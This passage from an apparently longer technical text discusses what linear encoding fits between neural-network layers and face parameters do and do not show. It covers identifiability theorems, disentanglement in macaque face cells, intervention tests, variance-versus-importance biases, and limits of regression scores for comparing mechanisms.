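| | Layer A (early) | Layer B (late, rectified) | Layer C (last, not rectified) |
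|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Shuffled face vectors | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Same layer, random weights | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Pixels | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Full quadratic | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Linear, fitted on the middle and tested on the edges | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.83 |
| Movement across the fitted direction | 35% | 3% | 5% |
| Reading | Partly linear, but no more so than the image | One direction followed by a threshold | Close to linear in this range, and training produced the fit |
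| Next step | Test shape and appearance separately | Refit the values before rectification | Try a second set of faces |

Layer A has a higher linear score than layer B, but its score is about the same as those of the pixels and the untrained network, and its activations change when faces move perpendicular to the fitted direction. Layer B's activations vary by only 3% in those directions, and quadratic regression more than doubles their explained variance. If a linear fit to layer B's values before rectification gave an R² near 1, the threshold would account for almost all of the layer's nonlinearity. If layer B's activations had varied by 60% perpendicular to the fitted direction, a threshold could not have explained the low score, and the researcher would need to look for interactions between parameters.

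## What a linear fit does not show about how the network works

Suppose a layer has passed every check so far. Its held-out R² is close to 1 on new people and far above the scores for pixels and for an untrained network, and adding nonlinear terms does not improve the fit. This fit alone does not show that the network computes the stimulus parameters of each picture, that each unit represents one parameter, that the network uses the parameters, or that the best-fitted ones matter most. Each of these claims needs its own test.

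### Recovering the generative parameters

Dong and colleagues took their scores as support for the idea that a recognition network recovers the variables that generated the image, but an image has no unique list of such variables. A program that draws a disc from its size s could draw an identical picture from log s. Suppose a unit's activation is exactly log s, and the sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A regression on log s explains all of the variance, while a regression on s explains 99% if the largest disc is twice the size of the smallest, 92% if it is ten times as large and 76% if it is a hundred times as large.

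Some description of the faces always gives a perfect fit. If a layer produces a different pattern of activations for every face, those patterns themselves describe the faces, and the layer's activity is trivially a linear function of them. A good fit is therefore informative only if the researcher chose the description beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the layer.

A better argument for recovery comes from theorems about what training does to a network's last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that give class y a probability proportional to

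exp(f(x)ᵀg(y))

where f(x) is the column of activations for image x and g(y) holds the output weights for class y. Most ordinary classifiers have this form, as does the language model GPT-2, whose classes are the possible next tokens. Suppose a second network, with activations f′ and weights g′, gives the same probabilities for every image. The two networks must then agree on the log odds between any two classes a and b:

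(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x)

If the layer has M units, M such pairs of classes give M linear equations. As long as the weight differences are linearly independent in both networks, solving these equations shows that the two networks' activations are related by a linear map, f′(x) = Af(x), with the same matrix A for every image.

This requires at least M + 1 classes, but VGG-Face learned to identify only 2,622 people, and its last hidden layer has 4,096 units. Those classes give at most 2,621 independent differences, so the argument leaves at least 1,475 of the layer's dimensions unconstrained.

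Real networks don't give identical probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues measured how closely trained networks were linearly related. In a simulated problem with 18 classes and a two-unit layer, the linear relationship between two networks became nearly perfect during training. For networks that learned from small photographs without labels, the relationship became closer to linear with more data and more hidden units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly related than three earlier layers, as the theorem would suggest.

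But the theorem relates networks only to each other. Two networks could match perfectly while both depended on the face vector in the same curved way. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, point out this gap and prove a stronger result, in which the true factors behind the images take the place of the second network. They assume that the factors form a vector z of length 1, and that each class c has a centre v_c around which its examples cluster with density proportional to exp(κv_cᵀz), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log odds between classes a and b as

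κ(v_a − v_b)ᵀz

which is linear in z. A classifier that minimises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, reproduces the true odds. Its own log odds are linear in its activations, so the same step as before makes the activations a linear function of z.

The derivation also shows that the distribution of the training images, not the parameters the drawing program uses, determines which description the network recovers. In a one-dimensional version, suppose that log size is normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in every class. The log odds are then linear in log size, and so are the activations. If size itself has that distribution, both are linear in size.

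In simulations with 100 classes, Reizinger and colleagues decoded the true factors with an R² of 99.8% when there were five factors, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with 20. Accuracy fell as the number of factors grew, and a face vector has 50 parameters. With five factors, replacing the assumed distribution with a normal one barely changed R² (99.6%), but a Laplace distribution lowered it to 85.4%, and much tighter clusters lowered it to 65.5%.

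They also trained a ResNet to report only the category of the object in a picture, then decoded other properties from its activations. Predictions of object size in 3D Shapes correlated with the truth at 0.99, compared with 0.21 for predictions from pixels. For an object's horizontal position in photographs of a real robot arm, the correlations were 0.83 from activations and 0.14 from pixels. This is fairly impressive, since the training labels contained no direct information about size or position. For position in dSprites, though, predictions from pixels alone had a correlation of 0.92.

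For a face-recognition network, several of the theorem's assumptions look doubtful.

| Assumption | Why it may fail for faces |
|---|---|
| Examples of a class spread equally in every direction around its centre | Pictures of one person can vary far more in head angle and lighting than in jaw width |
| The class centres span the whole space of factors | In Multi-PIE, everyone appears under the same lights, so people do not differ in their average lighting |
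| The factors lie on a sphere | The orientation of a head in three dimensions has a different topology |
| The layer has as many units as there are factors | The tested layers have hundreds or thousands of units for 50 parameters |
| Training reaches the lowest possible loss | Real training has limited data and may stop elsewhere |

The second row matters most because, if lighting carries no information about who someone is, a network trained on identity can reach the lowest possible loss without retaining any information about lighting. Training on identity therefore gives no general reason to expect the last hidden layer to encode all 50 parameters.

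The theorem's conclusion covers encoding as well as decoding. If it held for the 50 face parameters, the encoding scores on redrawn faces would be close to 1. Dong and colleagues found averages of about 0.6 at best, so either those networks don't meet the theorem's conditions or the active appearance model is not the description that training favours. I expect both are true, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

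### One unit, one parameter

Neither theorem specifies the linear map, so neither has any bearing on individual units. Mixing a layer's units can change their encoding scores without changing the information in the layer. Suppose a layer has two units, each with a variance of 1. The first equals a parameter x, and the second is a nonlinear function of the face that is uncorrelated with x. Their encoding scores are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. If we replace the two units with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, both new units correlate with x at 0.71, so the mean score rises to 0.71.

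A decoder recovers x perfectly from either pair. In general, multiplying the activations r by any invertible matrix A leaves the predictions of an unregularised decoding regression unchanged, because the fitted weights gain a factor of A⁻¹ that cancels A. Ridge regression has this property only if A is a rotation or reflection, as in the example.

Even a perfect encoding score doesn't show that a unit represents a single parameter. A unit whose activity equals x and a unit whose activity equals (x + y)/√2 both score 1 in a regression on x and y. Telling them apart requires looking at how the regression weights are distributed over the parameters.

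Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) did this for macaque face cells in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, reusing the AM recordings from the comparison of face descriptions. Their main model was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty, weighted by β, that encourages each unit in its compressed layer to vary independently of the others. They predicted each cell's activity from the model's units with lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, and calculated an alignment score from how concentrated the remaining weights were. With ten units, and ignoring how the score weights different cells, a cell predicted by one unit gets 1, a cell that depends equally on two gets 0.70, and one that depends equally on all ten gets 0.

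The β-VAE had higher alignment than every alternative, including the active appearance model and VGG-Face. It scored about as well as small groups of real cells used in place of model units. Across 400 trained β-VAEs, alignment correlated at 0.96 with a separate measure of how well each model disentangled the faces.

Higgins and colleagues then replaced the cells with random weighted averages of cells, and alignment dropped sharply. This supports the idea that individual cells, and not just the population as a whole, correspond to the model's units. However, all the weights were positive, so the averages would have correlated with one another at about 0.64 even if the original cells had been uncorrelated. The control therefore changed more than the choice of axes. A random rotation would be a cleaner test and is easy to run on a network layer.

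They also matched each model unit to one cell, predicted the unit from that cell alone, and used the predictions to draw 62 faces that the model had not seen in training. The β-VAE needed 12 cells, compared with 27 for an ordinary variational autoencoder and 30 for a plain autoencoder. When 300 people compared the faces, the β-VAE's were not significantly better or worse than the ordinary variational autoencoder's, so its advantage was that it needed fewer cells.

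Only about 10% of the cells had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 parameters of the active appearance model together. When people chose labels, such as "age" or "smiling", for 11 of the β-VAE's units, an average of 32.1% chose the most popular one, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Some units therefore have a recognisable meaning, but many have no obvious one.

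### Whether the network uses the information

A layer can encode a parameter that the rest of the network does not use. For example, an encoding regression can perfectly fit the units that vary with jaw width even if the next layer has zero weight on all of them. To check whether the network uses a parameter, researchers usually change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

The encoding regression supplies the direction. The column Tⱼ of T holds the change in every unit's activation when parameter j rises by one and the other parameters stay fixed. The researcher runs a held-out face through the network as far as the layer, replaces its activations r with

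r + αTⱼ

and lets the rest of the network finish the calculation. The step α should stay within the range that the parameter covers in real faces. The decoder's weights are a poor substitute for Tⱼ, because some of them may serve only to cancel unrelated variation, like the shadow in the earlier example. Random directions of the same length show how much the output changes after any disturbance of that size, and the columns for other parameters show whether the effect is specific.

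With generated faces, the researcher can also redraw the face with parameter j raised by α, run the new picture through the whole network, and compare the effect on the output with that of adding αTⱼ to the layer's activations r. In an exactly linear layer, redrawing produces the activations r + αTⱼ, so the two methods must have the same effect if all information passes through that layer. In a partly linear layer, redrawing also changes the residual. If redrawing changes the output much more than shifting the activations does, the network relies mainly on the nonlinear part of its response to that parameter, which the encoding regression misses.

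*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes this kind of intervention on a small network with 32 binary inputs. The network's outputs were an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The researchers used a regression to predict the activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. They could flip the output for the easy feature on every test item without changing the output for the hard one. They could also flip the output for the hard feature without changing the output for the easy one, except when the shift was extremely large.

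That network offered favourable conditions, because the layer fed directly into the outputs and the researchers had trained the network to output exactly those two features. Gupta and colleagues' test of the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, had the opposite result. A null result is not conclusive, though, because the network may carry the same information along another route or use it for an output that was not measured.

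### Variance and importance

A parameter that explains more of a layer's variance does not necessarily have a larger effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has two units that encode different parameters, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first unit accounts for 99% of the layer's variance. If the output has a weight of 1 on the first unit and 10 on the second, both parameters affect the output equally.

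Trained networks show similar imbalances. In the experiment with easy and hard features, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%, even though the network learned both perfectly and each affected only one output. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one, so labelling each unit with its best-fitting parameter would have hidden most of the network's information about the hard feature.

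Lampinen and colleagues traced part of the gap to the order in which the network learned the features. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that not both are, or it can check for each of the two valid combinations separately. These methods produce different activations, and a regression on the final answer misses much of the variance from the intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also used every possible pattern of the relevant inputs as predictors.

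The variance a feature explains also depends on how common the feature is in the training data. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network was perfectly accurate on both. In a face network trained mostly on people without glasses, glasses might therefore explain little of the variance in activity even if the network detects them reliably.

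No simple correction will remove these biases, because their direction can change. When networks were trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour, the easiest of the three, explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape explained the most in ResNets, by a wide margin. In some small networks trained with dropout, certain training methods produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Measuring the parameters' effect on the output is a better way to find out which ones matter than ranking them by explained variance.

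### Similar scores and similar mechanisms

Researchers sometimes go further and treat a shared linear fit as a sign that two systems work alike, as Dong and colleagues did for networks and macaque face cells. But if two systems are exact linear functions of the same 50 parameters, and the first one's weights T₁ have full column rank, then one can predict the second system's activations from the first:

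r₂ = T₂T₁⁺(r₁ − b₁) + b₂

where T₁⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T₁. The prediction is perfect however differently the two systems arrive at their activations. One could be a deep network and the other a table of stored answers.

Han and colleagues tested how well regression scores can identify a mechanism when the right answer is known. They recorded from an artificial network, the target, instead of a brain, and predicted its units' activity from the features of six candidate networks. The candidates included convolutional networks, a recurrent network with feedback connections (CORnet-S), and a vision transformer, which uses attention. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random starting point. The recordings had no noise, so identifying the target should have been much easier than it would be with a brain.

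The matching architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of three of the targets. For example, CORnet-S, which is recurrent, best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A researcher who trusted that score would have concluded that ResNet18 was recurrent.

Photographs and realistic pictures of objects distinguished the candidates better than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. A second measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between images, identified the correct architecture for every target in the main comparison, although some wrong candidates scored almost as well.

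Han and colleagues also tested whether the scores could at least separate broad types of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers as predictors of three targets, leaving out any candidate identical to the target. Regression scores did not differ significantly between the two types for ten of the target layers. Centred kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly for 15 layers, so the method's success in the first test did not carry over to this harder one.

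In Han and colleagues' comparison with real recordings, AlexNet's features predicted macaque visual cortex about as well as they predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different starting point. This is an even bigger problem for ranking models of the brain by such scores, because the scores would rate the brain and another AlexNet as about equally good matches for AlexNet. Han and colleagues recommend testing the architecture separately, or designing stimuli for which the competing mechanisms would produce different responses. For example, to distinguish a network with only local connections from one with dense connections, a researcher could change two distant parts of an image together and check whether the response differs from the sum of the two separate effects.
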